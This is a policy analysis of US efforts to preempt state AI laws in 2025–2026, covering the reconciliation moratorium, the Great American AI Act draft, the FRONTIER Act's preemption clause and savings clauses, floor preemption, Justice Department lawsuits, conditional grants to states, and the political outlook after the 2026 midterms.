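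The Byrd rule only partly explains why the 2025 moratorium came without a federal standard. The House did not have to satisfy that rule, and its ban had no standard either. A few months later, the defense bill could have included federal rules, but Steve Scalise reportedly planned another ban. Many sponsors evidently wanted a freeze even without federal rules. But reconciliation did rule out the most obvious compromise. Marsha Blackburn wanted federal protections for children and performers before Congress blocked state laws. Ted Cruz could not have put those protections in a budget bill, so he could offer her only a shorter pause and more exemptions.

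### The trade in ordinary bills

The legislative framework that the White House published on March 20, 2026 went beyond a freeze on state AI laws. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", in the same spirit as Trump's executive order. It also asked Congress to leave states free to enforce general child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, Congress would require AI services that minors are likely to use to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and would protect households from higher electricity bills caused by new data centers. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

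The framework was only a set of recommendations, and any bill based on it needed Democratic votes. Charlie Bullock wrote for LawAI that Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat willing to sign on to preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, had moved her to support a bill. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that an AI law would last only "if it's written by both parties".

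Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would block a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", which for a state legislature would have meant the same as preempted.

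Under the draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' confidential safety information and could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The office compared this to COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law. States that accepted Cruz's grants would have received money but no federal rules to enforce.

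The draft also contained parts of several bipartisan bills on subjects such as fraud, whistleblowers and data center energy efficiency, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Sponsors of an ordinary bill can add such provisions to attract votes, but most of these provisions would have little chance of surviving the Byrd rule in a budget reconciliation bill.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft bipartisan AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article still described the bill as the best chance so far for significant federal action. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun running advertisements against preemption in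 Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) expected preemption to require a deal between the parties, even though all three branches of the federal government were now involved.

### What the FRONTIER Act would block

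Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and larger developers would have more duties. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. That test would cover a company that spends heavily but earns little, which the June draft's $500 million revenue test would have missed. The very largest developers would also have to hire an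 independent verification organization, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

The preemption clause in section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers three subjects: risk disclosures, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The first two concern only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. California's training-data law would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

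Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still:

- enforce general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate businesses and people that use AI, as long as the rules put no duties on developers about how they build or release models;
- protect minors from harms caused by AI;
- decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

The sponsors gave up much of the June draft's scope, but they also dropped its three-year limit, so a state that lost its frontier safety law would lose it until Congress changed the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill includes no way for whistleblowers to report violations. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by "a developer" and a whistleblower is usually an employee.

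The wording of Section 9 would cause disputes. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. If "new" means later than the federal act, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already in force. The sponsors plainly meant otherwise, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they were targeting. But a judge would begin with the text, so California would have an argument that SB 53 survives.

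The incident-reporting subject is also broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risks. Section 9 could therefore block a state from requiring the maker of a small AI program that reads X-rays to report dangerous errors, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to that company. A court might avoid this result by relying on the heading, which refers to "frontier AI incident reporting".

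The bill's timing could also leave a gap in enforcement. Developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their federal safety frameworks, but section 9 has no delayed starting date. On the sponsors' reading, states would lose the power to enforce their frameworks as soon as the president signed the bill. The gap might do little harm, since the main developers already publish safety plans, but nobody could compel them to follow those plans in the meantime.

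The bill nearly meets Steinhauser's test for frontier safety laws. A violation lasting 30 days could bring fines of up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation under New York's RAISE Act. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

Carson's complaint about a ceiling is harder to answer. An official appointed by the commerce secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a state could not demand more. Trump has told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that burden companies too much. The official would have to review the requirements every year, so a willing administration could keep them up to date with the technology, but one hostile to AI rules could write weak requirements.

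### Floor preemption

Trahan proposed a way around this problem on November 19, after the midterm elections. Her "floor preemption" would override state laws weaker than the bill but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Her proposal would remove most of what Republicans got from the original bargain. A developer releases the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state would in effect set the national rule. Companies would gain little from overriding weaker state laws, because a developer that met a stricter federal standard would usually satisfy those laws anyway. Supporters of a floor can reply that state frontier laws are similar today and that a national minimum would still cover developers if those states repealed them. But *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce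 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promotes the bill as "a uniform national standard", which a floor would not provide.

Courts would also need a way to compare laws. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report any serious incident, while a state required a report within 72 hours but only if someone was injured. The state's deadline is shorter, but its rule covers fewer incidents. A judge who compared the two rules as a whole might strike down the state's, while one who compared them point by point might uphold the 72-hour deadline for incidents that cause injuries. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by letting a state enforce any requirement that a company can meet while also obeying the federal one, which is close to how the law works when Congress includes no preemption clause.

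### Lawsuits and policy statements

The executive branch can challenge state AI laws without Congress, but it cannot replace them. Trump's order gave the Justice Department's AI task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws. When the plan leaked in November 2025, Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, objected that the department had no federal standard to enforce and would be "using litigation to create one", she told the IAPP (*Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*).

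Lawsuits may be of limited use to the Justice Department because a judge who strikes down a state law leaves companies with no rule on the subject. Each suit also challenges only one law and must identify a constitutional defect, such as discrimination against companies from other states or a requirement that a company publish statements it disagrees with. Lawsuits therefore suit a law like Colorado's original AI Act much better than a frontier AI law that requires companies to publish safety plans they already write. A suit can still work without a ruling if the state gives in first, as Colorado may have done.

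The FTC's proposed policy statement is weaker still. The commission voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on it, and it was still a proposal in late November. It deals with the accuracy of AI systems, so it has little to do with safety plans or incident reports. A state could ignore its claim about preemption until a court upheld that claim, and a later commission could withdraw the statement.

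### Paying states to regulate AI

A future majority could use reconciliation to offer states money for adopting AI safety laws, much as Congress once paid them to lower the blood-alcohol limit. This would let a bare majority promote safety rules that the Byrd rule would bar it from imposing on companies.

Paying states to pass frontier safety laws would be a poor use of federal money. A few states already regulate the largest developers, and dozens more states passing the same law would add little, because the developers' safety plans cover models that people use everywhere. Congress would get more from paying states to regulate how local landlords, employers and hospitals use AI, since each of those laws mainly protects people in its own state. For frontier AI, Congress could pay for staff to enforce existing laws.

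Congress could offer $500 million over five years to states that require landlords who screen tenants with AI to let rejected applicants appeal to a person. The grants are outlays and the state law is a condition for receiving them, so the provision should pass test A. The committee that writes it may need savings elsewhere to meet its budget target under test B, and must oversee the grant program to satisfy test C. For test D, the sponsors would follow the June 2025 advice on the AI moratorium and attach the condition only to the new money. They would also leave out any federal right for tenants to sue a state that did not comply. Under test E, permanent grants would need matching savings in later years, so the grants would probably be temporary.

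The *Dole* limits would be easier to satisfy than they were for the moratorium. Congress could give clear notice by listing exactly what a state's law must contain, as it did with the 0.08 limit. The grants could pay for running the appeals program, so they would easily meet the relatedness requirement and would be consistent even with Justice O'Connor's stricter test. A pause on AI laws costs a state almost nothing to carry out, so Cruz had to attach it to money for something else.

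Congress may not pay states to violate the Constitution. That limit would matter more if Congress paid states to pass disclosure laws than it did for the moratorium. A state violates no one's constitutional rights by declining to regulate, but a law that forces companies to publish information might violate the First Amendment, and federal funding would not fix that.

A coercion claim would be as weak as one against the $500 million in Cruz's final text. But an equal share of that sum, about $9 million, would go further here. It could employ nine specialists for five years at $200,000 a year each, enough to staff a small AI office in a state that already wanted one.

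The highway record suggests that such rewards would persuade few reluctant states. Threatening existing grants would work better, but the June 2025 advice and the Medicaid ruling would be obstacles. The laws that states did pass might last longer than a pause, because the legislature would have to vote to repeal them.

### What changes in January 2027

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) does not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state AI laws, even though Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Trump stays in office until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so for two years neither party can pass an AI law without the other's consent.

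That closes the reconciliation route to both parties for the rest of Trump's term. Republicans will no longer write the budget resolution that starts the process, so they cannot bring back Cruz's condition. Democrats could pass grants for AI safety laws with a simple majority, but Trump would almost certainly veto them. The first realistic chance for such grants is 2029, if Democrats win the presidency and keep Congress.

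Spending bills could become more useful to states than to their opponents. One annual bill funds both the Commerce Department and the Justice Department. Democrats could add a limitation barring Commerce from using the money to carry out the AI condition on broadband grants, and barring Justice from using it to sue states over AI laws. A limitation works well here because it would govern only what federal agencies do. To stop it, Trump would have to veto the funding for both departments. But Democrats will need Republican votes unless they hold 60 Senate seats, and the limitation would normally last a year. It also would not stop a company such as xAI from suing a state itself.

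Ordinary legislation remains the only way to get a national standard. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Democratic leaders will then decide whether the House votes on it, and can insist on a federal minimum that states can exceed. Senate Republicans can still block the bill and Trump can refuse to sign it, so companies that want uniform rules will keep some bargaining power.

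The administration keeps every tool it has used since December 2025, because none required a vote in Congress. Commerce can still publish its list of onerous state laws, and NTIA can still write its AI condition. The Justice Department can bring more suits unless Congress cuts off funding. Democratic committee chairs can summon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the missing BEAD guidance, but they cannot make him drop the condition without a law. The FRONTIER Act would restrict the president in one respect, by making its section on emergency orders the only way for any federal official to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
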